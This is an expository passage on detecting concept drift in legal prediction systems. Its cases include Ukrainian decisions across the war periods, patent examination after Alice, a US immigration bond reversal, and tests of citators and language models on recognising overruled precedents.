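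Santosh and colleagues also found that the vocabulary of the recent half was closer to that of the test documents, both overall and among documents with the same label. These comparisons measure P(X) and P(X|Y), and a new mix of cases can change both without concept drift. Four of the six tasks involved assigning subject headings to legislation, so they had no legal outcome that could change.

### Ukrainian decisions before and after the invasion

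Ovcharov tested the same idea on 428,000 Ukrainian civil and commercial decisions from three periods: 2008–2013, before the war; 2014–2021, after the annexation of Crimea; and 2022–2026, after the full-scale invasion. Versions of XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual language model, used the facts section of each decision to predict whether the court granted the claim, granted part of it or dismissed it. The table gives macro-F1 for the larger general-purpose version.

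| Training period | Tested on 2008–2013 | Tested on 2014–2021 | Tested on 2022–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2013 | 68.2 | 54.1 | 41.0 |
| 2014–2021 | 73.2 | 66.4 | 51.4 |
| 2022–2026 | 68.6 | 64.3 | 59.1 |

The model trained before the war lost 27.2 points on decisions issued after the invasion, the largest loss among the four versions tested. The smaller general-purpose version lost 20.3 points. Two versions also trained on a large collection of legal texts lost 11 to 12 points, but they started from lower scores.

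These results are a clear warning about old models but much less clear evidence of a change in the law, because part of the loss has nothing to do with outdated training. The model trained on decisions from 2022–2026 scored only 59.1 on that period, 9.1 points below the pre-war model's score on its own period. The other 18.1 points of the loss are the gap between the two models on the recent cases. Concept drift could explain some of that gap, but so could types of dispute that were rare before the war.

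How much of the loss can be recovered by training on recent decisions also depends on the model. Ovcharov (2026) trained a simpler classifier on word frequencies in a companion paper, *Tokenizer Fertility and Zero-Shot Performance of Foundation Models on Ukrainian Legal Text*, using a sample that also included criminal and administrative cases. Its accuracy fell by 27.9 points between the first and last periods, from 86.5% to 58.6%. Training on recent decisions raised accuracy only to 69.3%, leaving 17.2 of the 27.9 points unrecovered.

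The companion paper also tested two general language models, Nemotron Super 3 and Qwen3 235B, without training them on decisions from any of the periods. Nemotron's accuracy fell from 90.5% on pre-war decisions to 61.3% on post-invasion decisions, and Qwen3's fell from 88.1% to 66.1%. The usual explanation, that a model was fitted to pre-war outcomes, does not apply here, though both models may have known more about older law. But if they received the full text of each decision, as in the paper's main test, they only had to read the outcome, not predict it. A new rule would not make a stated outcome harder to read, so the cause would more likely be the labels or the way judges wrote.

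Some of the labels may be wrong. A program assigned them by searching the operative part of each decision for set phrases. When Ovcharov checked 300 decisions with the help of two language models, about 9% of the program's labels appeared to be wrong, and one of the models disputed all ten labels of "partly granted". In the larger study, that outcome accounts for 39% of the decisions in the first period and a third in the two later periods. If the program made more mistakes on recent decisions, measured accuracy would fall even if the law and the cases had not changed.

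For the smaller general-purpose version trained on pre-war decisions, the F1 score fell most for dismissed claims, by 21.8 points. Ovcharov attributes this to new grounds for dismissal under martial law, which would be concept drift if the same facts had previously led to a different result. But dismissals are also scarcer in the pre-war sample, so a model trained on it would tend to predict too few of them even without concept drift.

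### Why the losses in the two directions differ

A reversal of the law should make an old model less accurate on new cases and a new model less accurate on old ones. In the eviction example, the old model correctly predicts 740 of 1,000 cases decided after the notice ruling. A model trained after the ruling would predict a win for the tenant in every posted-notice case, so it would also correctly predict 740 of 1,000 older cases.

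The Ukrainian results look different because the model trained on post-invasion decisions scored 68.6 on pre-war decisions, slightly above the 68.2 of the model trained on pre-war decisions. Ovcharov's explanation is that legal language is additive. New statutes and concepts join the old ones without replacing them, so a model trained on recent decisions also learns about older law. This explanation fits the results, but it makes it doubtful that most of the loss is concept drift. If the new material mainly concerns situations that did not arise before, the mix of facts has changed, and courts may still decide the old facts the same way.

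The results do not rule out a reversal either. Courts after 2022 still decided some disputes under earlier law, as Chinese courts did after the Civil Code took effect. A model trained on those decisions could learn both rules and use dates or cited statutes to choose between them. It would then do well on pre-war cases even if the law had changed sharply.

Comparing whole periods cannot establish why the models performed worse, because too many things changed at once. About 40 courts in occupied territory stopped operating under Ukrainian jurisdiction after 2014, and displaced people brought new disputes over property. Martial law then changed procedural deadlines and the rules on appeals. Ovcharov also mentions charges of collaboration with the enemy, which were absent from the pre-war training data, but these cannot explain worse performance on a sample of civil and commercial cases.

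In another experiment, Ovcharov tried to show that the loss does not depend on the country. Training the smaller model on Swiss judgments before the pre-war Ukrainian ones raised its scores in all three periods, by 3.2 to 9.8 points, but its score still fell by 21.3 points between the first and last periods, compared with 20.3 without the Swiss judgments. Ovcharov concludes that the drift is a property of legal language in general. The experiment does not support such a broad conclusion, because all the test cases were Ukrainian and Swiss judgments would have taught the model little, if anything, about martial law in Ukraine.

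The study's practical advice is better supported. When the larger model learned from the three periods in chronological order, its score on decisions from after the invasion rose from 41.6 to 60.6, and its score on pre-war decisions rose slightly, from 70.1 to 71.9. In the reverse order, its score on the recent decisions fell from 62.1 to 49.9. Each figure comes from only one or two runs, but the results agree with the bankruptcy study that new cases work better when added to the old ones than when they replace them. This advice could be wrong after an outright reversal, because the model would then learn the wrong answer from the old cases.

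### Comparing the two periods on the same mix of cases

A better design would first make the cases comparable. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, split a model's loss of accuracy into a part due to different facts and a part due to different outcomes for the same facts. Let R_old(x) be the model's error rate on cases with facts x in the old period, and R_new(x) its error rate on such cases in the new one. Let S be a mix of facts that are common in both periods, and let E_S, E_old and E_new be averages over S and over the two periods' own mixes. Then

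increase in error = (E_S[R_old] − E_old[R_old]) + E_S[R_new − R_old] + (E_new[R_new] − E_S[R_new]).

The middle term measures the effect of a change in P(Y|X), because it compares the two periods on the same facts. The term before it measures the effect of moving from the old mix to the shared one, and the term after it measures the effect of moving from the shared mix to the new one.

Suppose the notice ruling and the surge of 500 commercial evictions occur in the same month, and the model gets 60% of the commercial cases right.

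| | Share of cases before | Share of cases after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice posted on the door | 20% | 13.3% | 90% | 10% |
| Other residential cases | 80% | 53.3% | 90% | 90% |
| Commercial cases | 0% | 33.3% | – | 60% |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 90% | 69.3% |

The error rate rises by 20.7 points. On the shared mix, which contains only residential cases, a fifth of them with posted notices, accuracy falls from 90% to 74%. The ruling therefore accounts for 16 of those points and the commercial cases for the other 4.7.

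Real files do not come sorted into three groups, so Cai and colleagues estimate the shared mix with a second classifier:

1. Combine equal numbers of old and new cases, and train the classifier to tell from the facts which period a case comes from.
2. Weight each old case by the probability that the classifier gives to the new period, and each new case by the probability that it gives to the old one.
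3. Compute the model's weighted error rate in each period and subtract the old rate from the new.

In the example, the commercial cases get a weight of 0 because the old period has none. Each old residential case gets a weight of 0.4 and each new one 0.6. The method requires outcomes from both periods, so it can explain a loss of accuracy but cannot warn of one earlier than an outcome-based monitor.

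Cai and colleagues tested the method on a case where they knew what had caused the drop in performance. They trained a model to predict employment from census data on people aged 25 or under, then applied it to the whole population. The method correctly attributed most of the drop to older people, who were absent from the training data.

Another of their tests shows how the method could mislead a court. A model trained in West Virginia was 70% accurate there but only 61% accurate in Maryland, and the method attributed much of the loss to a change in P(Y|X). The accuracy fell because the data left out education, which affects employment and differs between the two states. Once the researchers added education and retrained the model on West Virginia data, its accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%. Similarly, if more defendants appear without a lawyer in wartime and the file does not record this,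 their losses will look like a change in the law. The Ukrainian models are vulnerable to this problem because they process at most 512 tokens per decision, and a single Ukrainian legal term can take up three to five.

The text of a judgment usually contains dates and often cites recent statutes, so the second classifier could identify the period almost perfectly, and nearly every case would get a weight close to zero. A researcher would have to remove these signs of the period first. Some of them may matter to the outcome, such as a reference to martial law in a dispute over a missed deadline, so someone with legal knowledge has to decide what to remove.

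*When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) applies the same split to consumers simulated by language models. It lists overlap between the two groups as a requirement and notes that reweighting cannot correct a change in P(Y|X). Giving the old posted-notice cases more weight in training would only increase the confidence of predictions based on the overruled precedent. Correcting the model requires outcomes decided under the new rule.

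*A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026) describes a method for credit scores that have become worse at separating borrowers who default from those who repay. The method tests whether a change in the mix of borrowers explains the decline, then whether covariate shift does, and attributes the rest to concept drift. A court could follow the same steps, but the remainder would also include the effects of mislabelled outcomes and unrecorded facts. The remainder is an upper limit on concept drift only if the earlier steps have not already attributed some of the drift to other causes.

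A split of the overall loss can also hide local drift, which barely changes overall accuracy. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) therefore searches for subgroups in which one of the two shifts has caused a large loss. An expert has to set a minimum subgroup size and a minimum loss. If the minimum size is 5% of cases, the search could miss a ruling that affects 2%.

### Matching cases on either side of a ruling

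A researcher can start from one ruling with a known date instead of trying to explain a loss over several years. In the eviction example, the researcher would pair posted-notice cases decided under the old rule with cases that have the same recorded facts but were decided under the new one. If landlords win 90% of the first group and 10% of the second, the difference is hard to explain by a change in the mix of cases.

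A comparison group makes the result more convincing. Suppose judges became more sympathetic to tenants in general at the time of the ruling, and landlords' win rate in the other residential cases fell from 60% to 50%. The researcher would attribute about 70 of the 80 points to the ruling, assuming the trend affected both groups equally.

The most informative cases are those that landlords filed before the ruling but judges decided after it. These landlords had not yet adapted to the new requirement, though some may have settled or withdrawn their claims. The researcher also has to sort the cases by the law that applied to them. Sorting by judgment date would put some cases governed by the old law in the wrong group, as it would with the Chinese judgments that Huang and colleagues studied.

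Santosh and colleagues write that this kind of attribution may be infeasible for the European Court of Human Rights, because it would require several nearly identical cases with different outcomes, which are hard to find. It is easier for eviction courts and benefit agencies because they decide thousands of similar cases, which is also why someone would want to automate their work.

A study of this kind in Ukraine would examine one civil rule that changed under martial law, code the facts relevant to it, and compare courts that operated throughout. Lawyers would check the outcome labels. The study would cover far fewer than 428,000 decisions, but a difference in outcomes would be much better evidence of concept drift.

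### Keeping the case and changing the law

The Thai benchmark NitiBench+ allows an even closer comparison, though of language models' answers rather than court decisions. Akarajaradwong and colleagues gave 13 models the facts of decided cases and the statutory sections the court had applied. Each model answered once with the text in force on the date of the decision and once with the current text. Since the case and the model stayed the same, only the version of the law could explain a systematic difference between the answers.

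A panel of language models graded the answers from 0 to 10 on the scale that Thai bar examiners use. Using the current text lowered the average score by 0.45 points where an amendment had changed the rule, but made no difference where only the wording had changed. The average fell by 0.79 points where the section had been repealed, because there was no current text to supply. Most of the lost points came from weaker reasoning, and the effect on verdicts was smaller. With current law, agreement with the court's verdict fell from 59.2% to 57.6% for amended sections and from 58.4% to 53.9% for repealed ones.

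The length of an amendment was a poor guide to its importance. A section of the Bankruptcy Act used to protect certain buyers from "the two preceding sections". In 1999, lawmakers replaced that phrase with a reference to section 115 alone, so those buyers lost their protection against section 114. This short amendment reversed the answer in a 1996 case, while much longer revisions of other sections changed no answers. Checking which sections a model cites would not reveal that a rule had changed. When it had, the models' citation score fell by only 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, because the section number was usually still correct.

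The audit of Thai decisions described earlier also shows that statutes often change soon after a court applies them. Among cases from the 2010s, half cited a section that lawmakers rewrote within five years. The pace seems to be increasing, since the share of new Acts that amend or repeal earlier ones rose from 53% in the 2000s to 65% in the 2020s.

Researchers would need to know which version of the law governed each case to count changed outcomes as well as changed texts, but few datasets record this. Akarajaradwong and colleagues examined 53 legal benchmarks from 19 jurisdictions. Of these, 44 cite statutes at least partly in their model answers, but only 10 give the date of every item and only 9 identify the version of the statute. None of the 53 grades a model on whether it used the right version.

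Such benchmarks can become outdated without anyone noticing. The same team's earlier benchmark, NitiBench, contains 3,729 questions on the Thai Civil and Commercial Code, based on the 2024 text. Two years later, 2.3% of its citations no longer matched the law, including one to the minimum age for marriage. A model that correctly gave the current rule on such a question could lose marks.

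## What single rulings did to recorded decisions

A ruling with a known date can serve as a natural experiment if it affects some cases and leaves comparable ones alone. Economists at the US patent office used a 2014 Supreme Court ruling this way to measure how much examiners' decisions changed and how much examiners differed from one another. A 2025 reversal on immigration bond also left a dated record, but its own effect is much harder to isolate.

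### Patent eligibility after *Alice*

US law doesn't allow patents on abstract ideas. On 19 June 2014, in *Alice Corp. v. CLS Bank International*, the Supreme Court held that carrying out such an idea on an ordinary computer does not make it patentable. The Court did not define "abstract idea", so patent examiners had to work out the limits themselves. If an examiner finds the subject matter ineligible, the first written decision (the "first office action") contains a Section 101 rejection.

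Toole and Pairolero (2020), in *Adjusting to Alice*, compared 33 classes of technology that had come up in court cases about abstract ideas with 382 classes that had not. Their method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the unaffected group from the change in the affected one:

effect = (affected after − affected before) − (other after − other before).

| First office actions with a Section 101 rejection | Before *Alice* | After *Alice* | Change |
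|---|---|---|---|
| Affected technologies | 21.11% | 28.34% | +7.23 points |
| Other technologies | 5.42% | 6.18% | +0.76 points |
| Difference between the changes | | | +6.47 points |

As with the earlier comparison of eviction cases, this comparison gives the effect of the ruling only if both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Toole and Pairolero compared the groups month by month and found that the gap between them was steady from January 2013, apart from small deviations in two months. It widened sharply in July 2014, the first full month after the ruling.

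The raw comparison can still mislead if, for example, stricter examiners handled more of the affected applications after June 2014. A regression on about 1.03 million applications therefore controlled for the examiner, the technology class, the month and the breadth of the claims. It estimated an average effect of 4.66 percentage points. The effect grew over time, and by December 2015 a rejection in the affected classes was 31% more likely than in May 2014, relative to the other classes. On a base of 21%, that relative increase would be six or seven percentage points.

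Other results also suggest that the ruling caused the change. Rejections for obviousness, unclear drafting or lack of novelty, grounds that *Alice* did not address, did not jump. The effect was larger for applications written in more abstract language. The change was therefore local drift.

About 210 first actions are enough to detect a rise from 21% to 28%, by the formula used earlier for error rates, and examiners issued thousands a month in the affected classes. But Toole and Pairolero chose those classes with hindsight, from a list of litigated cases. The list includes whole classes such as drilling, lifts and drugs, where few applications can have depended on *Alice*, so the effect on software patents was probably larger than the average. A monitor running in July 2014 would have had to track many classes separately or guess which ones the ruling would affect.

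### Disagreement among decision-makers as a signal

Toole and Pairolero also measured how much examiners disagreed. For each technology class and half-year, they calculated the share of first actions in which each examiner made a Section 101 rejection, then took the variance of those shares. The variance is zero if every examiner rejects the same share of applications, and high if some reject 5% and others 60%, in which case an applicant's result depends heavily on who gets the file. By December 2015, this variance had risen by 26% in the affected classes relative to the others.

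Disagreement is an attractive drift signal because a monitor can compute it without knowing the right answers or storing predictions. The monitor can use first decisions, years before an appeal settles the law. Disagreement between fixed models cannot reveal a new rule, as shown earlier, but human decision-makers can read the ruling, and their decisions diverge because some apply it sooner or more broadly than others.

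In the eviction example, suppose a growing share q of judges applies the new rule on posted notices. Those judges find for the landlord in 10% of such cases, while the rest still do so in 90%. The variance between judges is then q(1 − q) × 0.8².

| Judges applying the new rule | Landlord wins, posted-notice cases | Variance between judges | Old model's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 0 | 10% |
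| 25% | 70% | 0.12 | 30% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.16 | 50% |
| 75% | 30% | 0.12 | 70% |
| 100% | 10% | 0 | 90% |

Disagreement among judges peaks halfway through the transition and returns to zero once they have all switched, which is when the model performs worst. If they all switch on the same day, disagreement never rises. It is therefore more useful for detecting a change in the law after a vague ruling like *Alice*, which decision-makers read differently for a long time, than after a clear one.

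The variance between examiners can also rise without more disagreement about the law, because its maximum depends on the average rejection rate. If that rate is p, the variance cannot exceed p(1 − p), which it reaches when each examiner rejects either everything or nothing. As the average rose from 21% to 28%, this maximum rose by 22%, from 0.167 to 0.203. The measured variance rose by 35%, from 0.091 to 0.123, so much of the increase could have come from the higher rejection rate alone. Toole and Pairolero controlled for the variation within each examiner's own decisions, which should absorb part of this effect.

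The sample also shrank every month, because the study used only applications filed before *Alice* and fewer of them were still awaiting a first action. Rates based on fewer decisions vary more by chance. When Toole and Pairolero ended the sample in 2015 instead of 2016, the estimated effect on the variance fell from 0.027 to 0.019. The smaller estimate was still statistically significant, so a real increase in disagreement seems likely, but its size is uncertain.

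The patent office later tried to make examination more consistent. A memorandum in April 2018 reduced Section 101 rejections in the affected classes by about 1.6 percentage points. Examiners' decisions also varied less afterward, but the USPTO's web summary of *Adjusting to Alice* (2020) shows a similar drop in variance in the other technologies, so the memorandum had no distinct effect on disagreement. Revised guidance in January 2019 had a much larger effect. Within a year, rejections in the affected classes had become 25% less likely and the variance in examiners' decisions had fallen by 44%.

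The 2019 change came from instructions to examiners, which do not bind the courts. Neither the statute nor *Alice* had changed. An outcome-based monitor would have detected the change just as it detected *Alice*, because it tracks how officials decide. Low disagreement among examiners also does not show that their decisions are correct, since they could all be following the same mistaken instruction.

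Automation also weakens the signal. If a machine decides every routine case, those cases have only one decision-maker, so there is nothing to compare. A court that samples files for human re-decision could restore the comparison by having two adjudicators decide the same file in some of those cases.

### Whether applicants redrafted their claims

Patent lawyers could also adapt their applications to *Alice*. An applicant who had planned to claim "a method of settling trades using a computer" could instead describe a specific improvement to the computer. Such redrafting changes the facts that the new rule is applied to, and it makes rejections rarer even though the rule remains just as strict.

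Toole and Pairolero saw this as a threat to their estimates, so they left out applications filed after the ruling. They also used only first actions, because applicants have had little contact with the examiner by then. Their results therefore show what happened to applications written without *Alice* in mind, but not how much redrafting took place. The average abstractness of the language in the affected classes, on the study's own scale, was 0.02416 before the ruling and 0.02419 after it. A detector that tracked this measure would have had almost no change to detect, even though rejections rose by about a third.

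The measured effect would probably have been smaller if the study had included the redrafted applications. A monitor that takes cases as they arrive cannot exclude them so easily. It should at least report results separately for cases filed before and after a ruling.

### How settlement can hide a new rule

Examiners have to decide every application they receive, but most civil disputes settle, and the ones that reach judgment are not typical. In *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, Priest and Klein (1984) argued that this selection could make the win rate at trial almost independent of the law.

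In their model, each side estimates the plaintiff's chance of winning. Let P_p be the plaintiff's estimate, P_d the defendant's, J the amount at stake, and C and S the two sides' combined costs of a trial and of a settlement. The parties go to trial only if

P_p − P_d > (C − S) / J.

If a trial costs the two sides $4,000 more than a settlement and the claim is worth $10,000, the case goes to trial only when the plaintiff's estimate of the plaintiff's chance of winning is over 40 percentage points higher than the defendant's. That rarely happens in a clear case, because both sides can see who would win, so most trials involve cases close to the legal line. When both sides have equal stakes and their estimates are accurate, plaintiffs win about half of these cases wherever the line is. If a court moves the line, the parties settle a different set of clear cases and take a different set of close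 ones to trial.

A separate hypothetical rule requires landlords to give "reasonable notice". There are 600 disputes a month, ten for each notice length from 1 to 60 days. Courts accept any notice over 20 days until the highest court requires more than 30. In the first scenario, the parties litigate only if the notice is within two days of the line, meaning 19 to 22 days under the old rule and 29 to 32 under the new one. The last row of the table also includes a tenth of the clear cases.

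| Disputes that reach judgment | Landlord wins, old rule | Landlord wins, new rule |
|---|---|---|
| All 600 | 400 (67%) | 300 (50%) |
| Only the 40 closest to the line | 20 (50%) | 20 (50%) |
| The 40 closest and a tenth of the rest (96) | 58 (60%) | 48 (50%) |

With complete selection, the win rate does not change, although 100 disputes a month now have the opposite correct outcome. In *Inferences from Litigated Cases*, Klerman and Lee (2014) replied that selection is only partial, so it reduces the effect of a legal change on the win rate without removing it. They reached this conclusion both in Priest and Klein's model and in models where one party knows more about the case than the other. In the last row, which illustrates their reply, the win rate at trial falls by 10 points instead of 17.

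Klerman and Lee's view seems more realistic for routine cases. Many tenants have no lawyer and cannot estimate their chances, and benefit agencies usually have to decide every claim. Priest and Klein's argument also assumes that the parties know the rule. Just after a surprising ruling they may not, so the win rate can change and then gradually return towards its old level as lawyers learn the new rule. A court that waits for a full year of data could miss this change.

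Selection is much less of a problem for a monitor that compares predictions with outcomes. Suppose an old model has learned the 20-day line perfectly. Under the old rule, it gets all 40 close cases right. Under the new rule, the close cases have notices of 29 to 32 days, so it predicts 40 landlord wins and is wrong about 20 of them. Its error rate rises from 0% to 50%, while the win rate stays at 50%. In the mixed sample, the error rate is 29% (28 of 96), compared with 17% across all 600 disputes, because litigation concentrates on cases near the new line, some of which the old model gets wrong. A real model would also have made mistakes near the old line, so the increase would be smaller.

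### What changed filings reveal

The proof that an input-based detector cannot detect a new rule no longer applies once people change what they file. In the original eviction example, 20% of files mention a notice posted on the door. Suppose that after the ruling this share falls by two percentage points a month as landlords switch to personal delivery. With 1,000 files a month, an alarm set at three standard errors would go off when the share fell below about 16.2%, at the end of the second month. By then, the model would have made about 272 additional wrong predictions (80% of the 340 posted-notice cases).

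A monitor that receives outcomes promptly would be much faster, because it needs only about 30 of them. But if the first outcomes under the new rule take six months to arrive, the change in filings appears first.

The alarm would still reveal little about the cause. Landlords might have switched because a courier firm cut its prices. The alarm would not help with routing either, because the errors are in the shrinking group of posted-notice cases, which still look routine.

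### The reversal on immigration bond

In the United States, immigration judges decide whether people facing deportation can leave detention on bond. On 5 September 2025, the Board of Immigration Appeals held in *Matter of Yajure Hurtado* (2025) that these judges have no authority to grant bond to people who are in the country without having been admitted. The Board relied on the wording of a provision in a 1996 statute. According to Roll Call's *Trump's immigration detention policy to face justices* (2026), every administration until 2025 had applied that provision to people who had recently entered the country. After the decision, someone who had crossed the border in 2005 and settled could no longer ask for bond, even though nothing in their file had changed.

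Judges denied about 36% of bond requests in 2024, 43% in 2025 and 55% in the first three months of 2026, according to government records cited in *'Deportation machine' or long-overdue enforcement?*, a report by the Los Angeles newsroom LAist. These averages understate the change for people covered by the ruling, because they include people it does not cover, such as those who were admitted on a visa and overstayed it.

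The timing does not match the ruling, though. The break in the national data comes around 10 November, two months after the Board's decision. Lawyers for detainees link it to internal emails in which, they have heard, judges were told to justify any grant of bond in writing. The government blanked out almost all of the emails before releasing them, so this explanation is unconfirmed. Michigan Public (2026), a radio network, analysed about 500 cases and found that denials in Michigan rose sharply only from mid-January 2026. The policy is also older than the ruling. TRAC (2025), a research centre at Syracuse University that collects court records, reported that the immigration enforcement agency had adopted it in a memo of 8 July 2025. A researcher who compared cases from just before and just after 5 September would have found a much smaller change than one who compared cases from before and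 after the November break.

There is also no obvious group of unaffected cases to compare with, as there was for *Alice*. LAist reports that bond requests rose from 34,845 in 2024 to 80,130 in 2025, so the mix of people asking may well have changed too. TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026) counts 279 judges who were fired or resigned over two fiscal years, 38% of those employed at the start. New appointments could raise denial rates or increase disagreement between judges without any change in the law.

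One way to account for turnover is to follow the same judges over time. TRAC did this for asylum decisions, which are separate from bond decisions. Of 130 judges who served throughout fiscal years 2021 to 2026, three-quarters had a higher denial rate at the end than at the start. Turnover therefore cannot explain the whole increase in asylum denials. However, the comparison does not separate the effect of a new rule from the effects of pressure on judges or a different mix of applicants.

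The ruling also affected which cases entered the record. If a judge has no authority to hold a hearing, there may be no decision on the merits to count. Published figures for early 2026 differ widely, perhaps for this reason. *In Overloaded Immigration Courts, Detainees Fight Long Odds* (Spoto, Crepeau and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 15,000 bond requests or hearings in January and February, three times as many as a year earlier. The newsletter Immigration TrendWire reports that hearings were down 80% from their peak and that only 326 people were released on bond in February. The designers of a monitor have to decide in advance whether a refusal to hold a hearing counts as a denial, or the monitor's error rate will depend on how refusals happen to be recorded.

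### When the courts disagree about the new rule

Federal courts mostly rejected the Board's reading. A California district court certified a nationwide class of detainees and declared the policy unlawful on 25 November 2025, according to the ACLU, a civil liberties organisation. In February 2026, the same court set the Board's decision aside, but an appeals court quickly limited that order to one part of California. On 2 June, in *Matter of N-A-G-C-* (2026), the Board still followed its earlier decision. *ICE Says It Can Detain Immigrants as Long as It Wants* (Villagran, 2026) reported that by September more than 500 federal judges had ruled against the policy, in some 20,000 cases. Nine federal appeals courts had rejected the government's reading and two had accepted it. On 1 October, the U.S. Supreme Court agreed to decide the question.

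Until it does, the correct outcome for the same facts depends on where the government holds the person, so it cannot be determined from a file that omits the place of detention. Even when the file records the location, the result depends on which decisions the monitor uses. A monitor that uses immigration judges' decisions would register a new rule from late 2025, while one that uses federal courts' decisions would indicate that, in most of the country, the old reading was correct all along. Federal decisions are the better guide to the law, but they are selective labels because they exist only for detainees who filed a petition.

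LAist reports nearly 60,000 of those petitions since January 2025, against an average of fewer than 1,000 a year over the previous 15 years. Someone who only counted federal court filings would have noticed a change in immigration detention, but could not have told whether the cause was a new reading of the statute or simply more arrests.

In one of LAist's cases, a 70-year-old street vendor who had lived in the country for 33 years asked for bond in February 2026. The immigration judge refused a hearing, citing the Board's decision, but a federal judge ordered one. The immigration judge then held a hearing and denied bond, finding that the man might flee, partly because he had entered illegally. After another federal order and a third denial, the federal judge ordered his release in June. The immigration court had recorded three denials, the first because the judge had no authority to grant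 bond and the others because he chose not to. A monitor that stored only "denied" would have missed this change of legal ground and the federal court's finding that the later hearings were unlawful.

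## Watching the law instead of the cases

A monitor that relies on decided outcomes cannot react to a new rule until judges have applied it, but the rule is usually public from the first day. Someone who reads the ruling on posted notices the afternoon it is issued can flag the change before the system handles many more files. This requires watching the governing law directly, since the model lacks it as an input. Amendment feeds already track changes to statutes, and citators track court decisions.

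### Amendment feeds

An amendment feed is a machine-readable list of changes to legislation. A useful entry identifies the provision and gives its old and new text, the commencement date and any transitional rule. The commencement date is often in the future, so the alert can come before the first affected case. If the legislature adds the words "in person" to the eviction statute from 1 January, a court can arrange in December for adjudicators to decide cases about notices given on or after that date. The machine can keep deciding cases about earlier notices under the old text.

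A feed shows that a text has changed, but not whether the change will affect any outcome. Many of the amendments in the Thai benchmark described earlier changed only the wording. A lawyer therefore has to read each alert that concerns the court's work. Some countries also lack a suitable official source, as researchers found when they tested date-limited retrieval in Germany.

### How often citators disagree

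Because a judgment does not come with a list of the cases it affects, lawyers rely on citators, services that label how later decisions treat an earlier one. "Overruled" means a court has rejected the earlier decision as a precedent, "criticised" means a court has questioned its reasoning, and "distinguished" means a court has found that it did not apply because the facts were different.

In 2018, the law librarian Paul Hellyer compared three commercial citators, Shepard's, KeyCite and BCite. He started with 73 decisions that a US federal appeals court had published in January 1984, and collected 357 later references to them that at least one citator had labelled negative. According to LLRX's *Is it a “Good” Case?* (2019), a review of the study, all three citators labelled the treatment negative in only 53 of the 357 references, and gave the same type of negative treatment in about 11%. Hellyer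 read the opinions and judged that Shepard's and KeyCite had missed or mislabelled about a third of the negative references, and BCite more than two-thirds.

The sample leaves out ordinary references that all three citators correctly ignored, which makes the citators look less consistent than they are in daily use. It also leaves out negative references that all three missed, so the true share of misses could be higher.

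For routing, a missing label is usually worse than a wrong one, because a lawyer who checks a "criticised" label can discover that the case was overruled. But a system that reacts only to the label "overruled" would miss an overruled case that had the wrong label. Hellyer's data included four cases that the US Supreme Court later overruled, and LLRX reports that one citator labelled three of them as something else. A court would do better to check every negative label on a precedent it relies on, even though most would not matter.

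Using two citators should also reduce misses. Filevine's *Open Letter to Users of Westlaw and LexisNexis* (2026) cites Susan Nevelow Mart's study of 90 cases, in which only 33% of the results from KeyCite and Shepard's overlapped. The study covered relevant later cases in general, so it does not measure how well the citators find overrulings. Filevine sells a competing AI-based citator, and the letter gives no error rate for it.

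### Whether language models can recognise an overruling

According to *Building a Citator with AI, A Progress Report* (Gao, 2025), US courts issue thousands of decisions a day, and publishers employ large teams of lawyers to analyse them. A language model could do this more cheaply if it were reliable enough. *LegalBench* (2023), a collection of legal tests for such models, includes a simple version of the task, in which the model decides whether a short excerpt overrules an earlier decision. In practice, the model also has to find the relevant passage in a long opinion and identify the decision it overrules.

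Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, tested this on 236 pairs of US Supreme Court cases. In each pair, a majority of the Court had explicitly overruled the earlier decision. The models received the full text of the later case, including any concurring and dissenting opinions, with a median length of 17,607 words. They had to do three things:

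1. Name every decision that the case overruled.
2. Answer "true", "false" or "unknown" when asked whether the later case overruled the earlier one. The correct answer was always "true".
3. Answer the same question with the two cases swapped. The correct answer was always "false", because a court cannot overrule a decision that does not exist yet.

| Model | Named every overruled case | Same task, rulings since 1954 | Confirmed the overruling | Rejected the swapped version |
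|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.3% | 74.7% | 42.4% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 71.2% | 82.5% | 75.4% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.5% | 39.0% | 6.4% | 62.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.1% | 2.6% | 1.3% | 97.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.8% | 1.3% | 11.9% | 91.9% |

Zhang and colleagues describe three types of error in the naming task. Sometimes a model found only some of the overruled cases. *Payne v. Tennessee* (1991) overruled two precedents, for example, but one model named only the more recent. In other answers, a model confused the overruled case with one the opinion only mentioned. Models also hallucinated cases that did not appear in the opinion. One answer listed a 1925 decision as overruled by a 1914 ruling.

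Accuracy was much lower on old opinions. GPT-5 named every overruled case in only 35.3% of the rulings from 1810 to 1881. This matters little for a monitor, which has to read new rulings. But the overrulings in the test were already public and often famous, so the models' training data may have included some of them. It could not have included a newly issued ruling.

The type of error in the second task matters for routing because a wrong "false" ends the matter, while an "unknown" can go to a lawyer. GPT-5 answered "false" for 55 of the 236 overrulings and "unknown" for 3. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "false" for only 5 and "unknown" for 131. If a lawyer checked every answer other than "false", 2% of the overrulings would have been missed with Gemini and 23% with GPT-5. However, a model that always answered "unknown" would have missed none. We can't tell how many needless checks Gemini's "unknown"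 answers would have caused, because the test included no later cases that discussed an earlier decision without overruling it.

In *Validate Your Authority*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) also included other kinds of treatment. They gave four models 239 of the references Hellyer studied, with the paragraphs that discussed the cited case. Gemini 2.5 Flash was best at sorting the references into five broad groups, with 79.1% accuracy. It found 21 of the 30 references to precedents that courts had overruled, reversed or otherwise invalidated, and wrongly put about 4 others in that group. Accuracy was lower with the detailed labels that commercial citators use, where GPT-5-mini did best with 67.7%.

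In the test, the model raised four false alarms for every 21 correct ones, but the ratio would be worse in ordinary use, where overrulings are much rarer. If 10 of 10,000 references invalidated a precedent and the model had the same error rates, it would find 7 of them and raise about 190 false alarms. The actual number of false alarms would probably be lower, because most of the other references in the test were also negative, which made them easier to confuse with an overruling than ordinary references are.

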